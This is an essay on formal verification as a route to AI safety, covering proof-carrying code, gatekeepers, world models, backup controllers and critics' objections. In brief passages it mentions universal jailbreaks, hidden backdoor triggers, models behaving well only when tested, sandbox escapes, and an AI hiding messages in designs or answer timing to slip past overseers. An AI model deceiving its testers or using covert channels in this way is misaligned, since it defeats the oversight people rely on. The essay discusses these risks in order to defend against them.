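# The case for proof over patching: what advocates of formal verification take from computer security for AI safety

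## What do these researchers think computer security's failures teach about AI?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system, as modelled, meets a precise written requirement. Chip makers and the builders of a small amount of critical software have relied on it for decades. Since about 2023, a group of AI safety researchers has argued that powerful AI needs it too. Their main evidence comes from computer security, where companies test a system, ship it, watch attackers break in, repair the hole and wait for the next one. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, makes the boldest version of the case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, makes a broader and more cautious version, and Tegmark and Omohundro are among its seventeen authors.

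The argument borrows its vocabulary from computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness in software, such as a line of code that copies an incoming message into memory without checking that it fits. An exploit is a way to use that weakness, such as a message long enough to spill into neighbouring memory, with contents that make the machine run the attacker's instructions. A patch is the repair that developers ship once someone has found the flaw. A red team is a group of people or AI systems that attack a system at its owner's request, to find its flaws before a real attacker does.

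Verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Take a program that adds two binary numbers digit by digit from the right, carrying a 1 where necessary. Its specification is that the output equals a + b for all whole numbers a and b. Testing a million pairs checks only those pairs, but a proof covers every pair. The proof shows that after k digits, the number written so far, plus 2^k if there is a carry, equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last k digits of a and b. This is true before the program starts, when both sides are zero, and adding the next two digits and the carry keeps it true. It therefore still holds when the digits run out and the program writes the final carry, so the output equals a + b.

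Tegmark uses addition as his example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add, translated the method it had learned into Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

A proof checker is a small program that mechanically confirms that each step of a proof is valid. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is quick, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker of only 300 lines of Python. People can therefore trust the checker without trusting the person or machine that wrote the proof. They still have to trust the specification. A program that meets the specification "the output equals a + b" might take a week to answer or send both numbers to a third party, because the specification doesn't prohibit either.

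### From one flaw to the demand for proof

The argument starts from an imbalance in computer security, where a defender has to close every way in and an attacker needs only one. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work on verified software, adds in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that this favours attackers even when the two sides are equally capable.

Testing does not remove the imbalance, because when a test finds nothing, the system may be clean or the testers may have missed a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully hardened operating systems. The bug let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

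Dalrymple and colleagues think AI models are worse in this respect. Someone who trains a model can plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard for others to find. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. They grant that testing can yield useful numbers. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably has a low failure rate. But that inference holds only if road conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around the car once they are used to it. Adversaries are the extreme case, because they look for the inputs that the testers left out.

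Tegmark and Omohundro also considered how strong the attacker would be. In 2023 they expected any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the board, to hack as well as the very best humans. Later evidence supports that expectation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Mythos Preview was a step up in a field already improving fast. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026), Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

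Tegmark holds that "trying is not enough" against such an opponent, or against a person using one. He wants the harm to be impossible, because no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is provably impossible. The researchers therefore conclude that safety requires a proof.

### The same pattern in AI models

The 2024 paper draws a direct parallel with AI. OpenAI and outside testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of release. The paper also cites civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

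The comparison with bridges supports only part of the conclusion. Engineers used better theory to lower the rate of bridge failures, but they didn't prove that no bridge can fall. People also don't normally search a bridge for the one rivet that would bring it down. The comparison is good evidence that developers of dangerous technology should have to give the public a numerical estimate of the risk, and Dalrymple and colleagues use it mainly to argue for that.

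AI safeguards have become much harder to break since ChatGPT, but testers still break them. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its red team had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. However, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose forty-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours across several model generations.

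In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. By October it reported that, for users without special clearance, its safeguards stopped all 50 tasks of a hacking benchmark at the first prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This is real progress, but a result on 50 tasks is open to the same doubt as any other test result. Needing several hours of expert work to get past safeguards will deter many human misusers, but it would be a weak defence against the superhuman adversary that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind.

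### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also make a more ambitious argument, meant to show that a system without a safety proof must have a way to fail. It rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his better-known incompleteness theorems). Let T be a set of axioms in first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical proof, and let φ be a statement in the same language. By the theorem, if φ is true in every structure that satisfies T, then φ has a proof from T. Equivalently, if φ has no proof from T, then some structure satisfies T and violates φ. Now let T describe a computer and let φ be "this computer never launches the missile". Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if φ has no proof, some sequence of events launches the missile, and a capable enough AI may find it.

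This is correct for a finite machine with a complete description, and showing it doesn't require Gödel. One can list every state the machine can reach and check each one. The list is a proof if no state is bad, and any bad state is a violation. The step fails if the description is incomplete, because the structure that violates φ may be a different machine that fits the same axioms.

A proof that lists every possible state of a machine exists mathematically, but it can be too long for anyone to write. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 2×10^90, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A short proof may also exist, just as a few lines can prove a fact about addition for infinitely many cases. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a short proof, and complexity theorists widely expect that some safe machines have none.

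If no proof of a system's safety exists, the system has a flaw, but a system may be perfectly safe even though nobody has found a proof. Where a flaw does exist, an attacker has to search the same enormous space to find it. A proof also applies only to the machine as described. If the description omits that activity in one row of memory cells can disturb the next, the missile may launch even though the proof is valid.

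Tegmark and Omohundro concede part of this. They write that infrastructure could in theory be safe without anyone stating or checking a proof, but that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, both of which a hostile AI could manipulate. This shifts the argument from whether a system is safe to whether anyone could justifiably be sure that it is, which makes the argument considerably stronger. A defender can add that complex systems are hardly ever safe by accident, so anyone who builds a safe one will already have had the makings of a proof. The history of computer security gives this claim some support, but it is an empirical generalisation, and the theorem adds no support for it.

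### From "the only path" to one part of a portfolio

The 2023 paper, subtitled *The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, claims that provable safety is the only path that *guarantees* control and that it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk. The first claim is close to true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. The second needs the further premise that systems without guarantees will fail, which does not follow from the completeness theorem.

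Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less. They still hold that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for highly capable systems. But their "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, can use an upper bound on the probability of harm where a full proof is infeasible. They want a research portfolio that runs from low-effort red-teaming to labour-intensive proofs, so that some protection is ready whenever dangerous systems arrive, and they want several layers of defence at once. They would count partial successes, such as verified sensors or remote kill switches, as useful in themselves. They also allow that their framework "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees, since someone might instead extract a readable policy from a trained model and prove properties of that policy directly. The premises about attackers and testing support this conclusion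 much better than they support the one from 2023.

By 2026 ARIA had drawn the most optimistic lesson from security, that the attacker's advantage is "an artefact of how we currently build software". Attacks on code work by driving a program into a state its designers did not intend. If engineers can specify everything the program may do, and prove that it never does anything else, there is no such state for an attacker to reach. On this reading, security's long run of failures is evidence against the way software is built now, but doesn't suggest that secure systems are impossible.

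ARIA limits the claim to what it calls pure cyber, attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. This excludes tricking employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels such as leaks through a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so the claim doesn't cover most of the damage. But ARIA argues that eliminating pure-cyber attacks would let defenders concentrate on the rest.

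### The rival lesson: find the flaws first

Another possible reading of the same history is that defenders kept losing because finding flaws was slow and expensive, and that AI has just made it cheap. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release after testing Mythos Preview. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Bobby Holley argues that attackers used to benefit from bugs that machines missed but a patient human could find. If machines find those too, months of searching no longer give attackers an advantage, and defenders have a chance to win "decisively". Defenders would need to show only that attackers' tools can't find any remaining flaws, not that no flaws remain. They can also run the search before they release the software.

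The security technologist Bruce Schneier agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

The largest trial of that condition so far is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview to secure their software. After about a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that the company had reported to open-source projects. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. The company concluded that checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress.

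Patching still lags far behind discovery. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws of all severities in open-source software, 5,087 reports to maintainers and 629 patches, about one for every eight reports. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reports that only 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger are marked "fixed". The ledger and the company's own dashboard have disagreed for months. In September, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Since then, the dashboard's total has grown by about 200 and the ledger's by 15. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% of the same flaws.

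Open source, however, is probably the hardest case for patching. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products. Companies can patch much faster when they repair their own code. For example, Anthropic's customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at building exploits, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. It could not determine the size of the gain in finding vulnerabilities, because Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models were already good at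 the job. Defenders can use a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers cannot do without one, and Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force everyone to patch much faster.

Even after one AI model finds few flaws in a program, the next may find more. In one of Epoch AI's cases, Mythos Preview found a single low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. By November, however, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's scanner. The project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, leaving as many as 15 that were. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also released Mythos 5.2, which the company says is better at finding bugs.

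In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, supports using AI to find and patch flaws but thinks it remains a cat-and-mouse game. She argues that better tools help attackers and defenders about equally, but that defenders also need time to get each fix through maintenance schedules, old systems and demands for uninterrupted service. Attackers can use that time, and each patch, once installed, fixes only one flaw.

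Her point about single holes seems to me the stronger one, given Anthropic's list. Most of the flaws with public identifiers on that list are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and they recur across programs. A proof that a program never accesses memory outside its allotment would rule out that whole class of error in the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust already provide much of this benefit without a full proof, so patching and verification are not the only options. Slow delivery is less clearly an argument for proof, because a verified replacement has to get through the same schedules and old systems as a patch, and someone has to write its specification first.

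## How would proof take the place of patching?

With patching, people find a program's flaws after it is running. Tegmark and Omohundro would instead let a program run only if it has a proof. People could not write that many proofs, so they would rely on AI, including untrusted AI, to write them.

An untrusted AI can do this job because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. With only two symbols, there are 2^40 strings of length 40, or about 1.1 trillion. The AI has to find a valid proof among them, but the checker reads only the one the AI submits, so the checker's work grows only in proportion to the proof's length.

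Splitting a proof makes the search much easier. Suppose an AI can search separately for the two 20-symbol halves of the 40-symbol proof. It then has to search 2^20 + 2^20 strings, about 2.1 million, which is roughly 524,000 times fewer than the 2^40 strings it would search for the whole proof. To split the proof, however, the AI needs an intermediate statement that the first half proves and the second half starts from. For a program that sorts a list and then returns the middle value, one half of the proof shows that the list is sorted after the first stage, and the other shows that the second stage returns the right value from any sorted list. Tegmark and Omohundro expect such statements to be available for most software, because good programmers already divide programs into parts and have an argument in mind for why each part works.

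An untrusted AI could still cheat by exploiting a bug in the checker, or by proving something subtly different from what people wanted. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but not the checker, and would leave the specification to humans, with AI helping to find omissions. In its 2024 programme plan, ARIA also wanted a formal proof that the checker is correct.

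### Code that carries its proof

Tegmark and Omohundro propose three steps. First, AI discovers an algorithm, usually by training a neural network. AI then rewrites the algorithm as proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Finally, a global industry standard ensures that powerful hardware and its operating systems run only such code, with stricter specifications for riskier uses.

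In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it has a certain property. He proposed it for modest properties such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. The computer that receives the program checks the proof, so its owner doesn't have to trust the sender. Checking doesn't have to slow the computer much, because the operating system can record which programs have already passed.

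A provable contract applies the same idea to physical actions. It is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it lets a device act. For example, a lock could open only for the correct key, or a plane could be prevented from flying into buildings. Tegmark and Omohundro describe it as a generalisation of the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction once its conditions are met. A provable meta-contract controls who may create or change other contracts, for example by fixing a voting procedure. At the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values that every other contract has to satisfy.

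One proposed contract would make AI chips depend on a steady supply of short-lived cryptographic tokens, so that a regulator could shut down an AI system by withholding them. The chips would also need protection against tampering, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect it and trigger the erasure of the chip's secret keys. They admit that attackers could then disable a device by triggering the erasure on purpose.

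Advocates would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them. The hardware standard matters because proof-carrying code offers no protection against an AI that someone runs on an ordinary chip. The plan therefore depends on political agreement as well as mathematics.

### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will "generally not be neural networks", because their inner workings look too messy to verify. They argue that replacing networks need not reduce performance. Networks are good at learning because small changes to their weights produce small changes in their output, so training can improve them step by step. After training, a network only carries out a fixed calculation, and they think ordinary software could do the same job just as efficiently.

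There are two ways to get that software. A language model can write it directly, which is called program synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI able to turn all of its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, by which point it could be too late. Alternatively, a different AI could study the trained network and work out its algorithm through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

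Tegmark's group tested the second route early on. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, on 62 small algorithmic tasks. Their method simplified each network into a machine with a finite number of states, then searched for a formula for how it moves between them. It produced working Python for 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve by writing code.

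Code is harder to recover from transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They often store many features in overlapping directions, so no single number inside the network corresponds to one program variable. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by building a transformer that keeps its variables separate, and recovered code from it about as well as the earlier method did from recurrent networks. But this doesn't help with networks already trained in the usual way.

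Any transformer is trivially a program, but it is hard to find one short enough to reason about. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer transformer to find the most frequent character in a string. A direct translation of the network ran to 16,201,616 lines, and automatic pruning reduced it to three. They counted a program as a success if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of random inputs. Their method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where the transformer had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training, and on nine of 14 formal languages where it had done so. It failed on every task where the transformer had not learned to handle longer inputs. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

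Work on real language models has so far produced only partial replacements. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) wrote Python programs to imitate attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a transformer draws on. They replaced the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads in models of up to three billion parameters. The smallest resulting increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 16%. In one of the models, deleting those heads did no more damage than replacing them.

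*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most impressive extraction result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays a version of the video game Breakout. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But the network was a program to begin with, since Astra had set only 4% of the weights, in effect compiling a few rules by hand. When Astra read networks that the researchers had trained normally on three new games, it recovered the board layout but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole. It had no tools for that test, so the result may understate what it could do.

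The same researchers asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without seeing any images. Its networks were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network. This suggests that the direct route is also difficult for tasks that nobody knows how to express as rules, although one attempt without data is a hard test.

None of these projects proved that the extracted program always matches the network, but Tegmark and Omohundro's design doesn't require an exact match. Its proof is about the program people deploy, so any mismatch makes the program less useful but doesn't invalidate the proof. The larger problem is that nobody has extracted a program that does most of what a language model does.

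### Checking a network instead of replacing it

The guaranteed safe AI approach of Dalrymple and colleagues can check what the network does without requiring anyone to understand the network itself. This check requires a description of the world in which the network acts.

For example, the specification for a heated tank might require every once-a-minute temperature reading to be at most 100 °C. The world model gives the next reading as T + u − 2 + d, where T is the current temperature, u is the heating the controller chooses (between 0 and 5 degrees), 2 is the heat the tank normally loses, and d is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The model gives no probabilities for d, so a proof has to cover every value in the range. If the real disturbance never exceeds 0.3, the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and possibly more.

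The verifier then checks the worst case, d = 1, in which the next reading is T + u − 1. This is at most 100 if u is at most 101 − T. At 98 °C, for example, the controller may add up to 3 degrees. If the tank starts at or below 100 and every action obeys this limit, every later reading is also at or below 100. A neural network can choose u by any method, perhaps to save energy, and the proof still holds if something blocks any choice above the limit.

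In the paper's formal definition, the policy π determines how the AI chooses actions, and the world model m gives the possible results of each action. The specification ψ assigns the pair a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of overheating. The verifier computes or estimates this number, ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if it falls within a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

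| Component | Lowest level | Intermediate levels | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models fully audited by experts; 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | 5: no model needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 2: ordinary language interpreted by a black-box AI; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
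| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: ad hoc tests; 4: automated red-teaming; 8: testing with a known bound on what remains uncovered; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, including a full proof | 10: the same, with a proof that people can read |

They count only verifier levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. The tank's specification is at level 3, and its proof is short enough for level 10. Even a level 10 proof establishes only what happens in the world model. If that model is a black-box simulator, someone still has to show that it resembles the tank.

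The world model may still be easier to write than a readable version of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, one line of arithmetic describes the tank, while a controller that also saves energy may be complicated. Given how little anyone has extracted in readable form from language models, this is a strong reason to prefer the design Dalrymple and colleagues propose where a good world model is available.

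The two designs overlap. Tegmark and Omohundro would also let an opaque AI recommend actions if it supplied proofs that those actions were safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues list replacing networks with verified software as one option.

### The gatekeeper and the backup controller

A gatekeeper is the part of the system that blocks unsafe choices by letting an AI's output take effect only if it passes verification. ARIA's 2024 plan used "gatekeeper" for a whole workflow in which AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, other models would search for proofs, and a training process would make the final network easier to verify. One sample specification required a probability below 10^-4 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

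People would review every change to the models and specifications, much as programmers review changes to code. If a specification turned out to omit something, someone would still have to correct it and obtain a new proof. In 2026 ARIA itself judged that timely international agreement on such a workflow had become less likely.

A gatekeeper also needs something to do when it rejects an action. In the tank, it can switch off the heater, but a real heating element stays hot for a while. Suppose the tank is at 99 °C and the element will heat it by another 4 degrees after switching off. The next reading could be 102, so it is already too late to keep the tank below the limit, even though it hasn't reached the limit yet.

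ARIA's 2024 plan describes a way around this, using a simple backup controller designed only to return the system to safety. Before each action, the verifier has to show that the backup could very likely still recover the system afterwards. If it can't show this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over immediately. The backup can very likely still recover the system at that point, because the verifier checked this before allowing the previous action. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the guarantee lasts as long as the system runs.

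The runtime monitor watches for signs that the world model is wrong. If the tank warms by 3 degrees with the heater off and the element cold, the model's assumption about disturbances has failed, and so has any proof that depends on it. Dalrymple and colleagues would then hand control to the backup, whose proof should rest on weaker assumptions so that the same error is less likely to make both controllers fail. The backup also has to suit the task, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

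By 2026 ARIA planned to certify the main controller, monitor and backup together. For complicated systems, such as a power grid with a neural controller, ARIA doubts that a conventional proof is always feasible and favours neural certificates. These are learned versions of a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum coming to rest. If such a quantity exists, the system settles down. Finding one is hard, but an AI can do it, and a small trusted program can check the result with far less effort.

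### How much the world model's errors matter

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If a model that has been right so far has a probability of at most ε of going wrong at the next step, it stays right for n steps with probability at least (1−ε)^n. A policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality as long as the model is right, so it stays safe for n steps with at least that probability.

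For n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.905 if ε is 10^-4 and 0.999 if ε is 10^-6. But 1,000 one-minute steps last less than 17 hours. Over a year, or 525,600 steps, the bound is only about 0.59 even if ε is 10^-6. The tank may be much safer than the bound implies, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to overheating and the monitor may catch it in time. To guarantee 99.9% safety for a year from the formula alone, ε would have to be about 2 × 10^-9.

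The value of ε is an assumption that the proof does not establish. Testing alone would take about 3,000 years of readings from one tank, without a model error, to give 95% confidence in a value that low. Engineers can test many tanks at once and know a good deal about how heat behaves, so they could justify a low ε much sooner. But they would still be assuming that future conditions will resemble past ones, and the same assumption limits the million-mile test of a self-driving car.

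## Can a proof cover dangers in the physical and social world?

One line of arithmetic can describe the heated tank, but the dangers people fear most from AI involve viruses, power grids and public opinion. Critics doubt that anyone can describe these well enough to prove anything useful about them. Dickson makes the most detailed case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, makes a shorter one in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The main replies are Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and a series of online comments by Omohundro.

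### Proofs are about models

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a verification tool to show that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail. Dickson points out that they did not prove anything about the descent, or about what a short circuit would do to the computer. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Since roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

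Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions a proof would need. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

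Ammann replies that the model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. The tank model is a sound overapproximation because it allows for larger disturbances than ever occur, and its proof needs the current temperature but not the position of every water molecule. She adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, but people using this one at least write them down where others can check them.

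But if a model allows for too much, no controller can be proved safe in it. The tank loses 2 degrees a minute, and the model allows for disturbances of up to 1 degree. Suppose an engineer who wasn't sure of the true figure allowed for 3. In the model, the tank could then gain a degree a minute with the heater off, so no controller would pass, even though the real tank is safe. Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. He also argued that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need a runtime monitor. The second point is weak, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is.

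The first point depends on the domain. Engineers routinely put limits on temperatures, loads and voltages. Ammann's own example of a good abstraction is less reassuring. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. The robot beat most people, but nobody has certified how much the springs can differ from real rubber. Ammann expects her approach to suit fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. That scope is reasonable, but it excludes much of what worries Dickson.

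### What counts as dangerous DNA

DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, and people worry that someone will use one to make a pathogen. As Hatfield-Dodds understands the 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro want each machine to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans. He says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus will do is to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A genetic sequence can also do harm without being a virus, for instance if someone inserts it into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

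In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro denies that he and Tegmark wanted machines to judge which DNA is safe. He says they assumed that a body such as a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to refuse all others in a way that no AI could bypass. Their 2023 paper gives a similarly narrow example, synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues went further in 2024. They want to bound the risk of harmful applications, so their proofs would have to account for the biology.

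A list of approved sequences makes the proof much easier, because comparing two sequences requires no biology. The board has to make the hard judgement about which sequences are safe, but it can leave out any it doubts. Such a list hinders researchers, who often need DNA that nobody has made before. A list of forbidden pathogens would hinder them less, but it would miss new pathogens, which a capable AI might design.

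Ammann proposes a check that would cover new viruses. It would model how each protein that a virus's genes encode interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus can't infect a person. The check would also flag some useful gene therapies, so she would develop antibodies against the suspicious proteins and forbid only those that no antibody can stop. She says all this is too hard for now. Even if the check worked, it would show only that a virus cannot enter human cells, so a virus that kills wheat or cattle would pass.

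The critics are right about the ambitious version of the proposal. The version with a list of permitted sequences is feasible because the proof doesn't have to establish what is harmful.

### Language and people

Harm in conversation is even harder to specify. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A real photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech. Ammann agrees that her approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

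This concession is part of what frustrates Hatfield-Dodds. In his comment on her post, he complains that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but call it necessary for near-future AI when discussing its importance. He grants that different people often make the two claims.

Ammann would keep the most capable AIs from conversing with people. An AI too manipulative to talk to could still deliver engineering designs with proofs attached. It might hide a message in the details of a design, so she would also require a proof that no other design meets the specification. The AI could then communicate at most one bit, by giving the design or declining to. If 1,024 designs were acceptable, its choice among them could carry about ten bits, and people would have to decide how many bits they could tolerate.

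One commenter on the post pointed out that the AI could also send information through the time or energy it takes to answer. Another asked how much economically valuable work such AIs could do if people used them only for problems with a provably unique solution. Probably not much, since most engineering problems have many good solutions, unless people accept the looser limit. The method reduces the risk of manipulation by ruling out most current uses of language models.

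### Networks and tools

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small AI model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Treating the weights as exact real numbers would be simpler, but computers round their results, so a theorem about real numbers may not hold on a computer. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0 instead of 1.

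Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro agrees for transformers. They answer that a gatekeeper checks what the network proposes, so nobody has to prove anything about the weights. This is a good answer wherever someone can write the gatekeeper's specification.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit software will ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Attempts to extract programs from networks have so far given little reason to disagree. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks. In his comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro writes that "there is no need to eliminate machine learning", as long as the AI accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. He can answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection this way because he now relies less on replacing the network.

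An AI that only solves the problems people give it is a tool, without goals of its own. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this arrangement is unstable because anyone can turn the tool into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it for the best next action and send the answer to a robot. Omohundro accepts the danger and sees it as a reason to protect the infrastructure that such an agent would attack. He says the problem would be simpler if powerful AI always needed enormous data centres, which governments can regulate, but he worries that models small enough for a phone may be able to do harm. In that case, gatekeepers would have to protect every machine worth attacking, even from AIs whose owners never agreed to any checks.

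### Is this the machine in the proof?

A buyer who receives a machine and a valid proof still has to check that the proof applies to that machine. Dickson points out that the manufacturer may have made a mistake or added a backdoor. Checking could require taking the machine apart and having its full design, and that access creates its own security risks. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

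Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system. In one common method, a chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running with a secret key. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the proof. This identifies the software if the chip reports the fingerprint correctly. The check cannot show that the factory built the chip as designed, and Ammann accepts that people also need to know that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

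Guarantees about hardware therefore still require continuing inspections, as Dickson concluded for physical systems. Inspecting a few chip factories would be a much smaller job than inspecting every machine that uses their chips, but it wouldn't catch tampering that happens after delivery.

### Impossibility theorems

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out provably safe general AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. People trust the system if they assume it is safe. The system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem a human can provably solve. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once.

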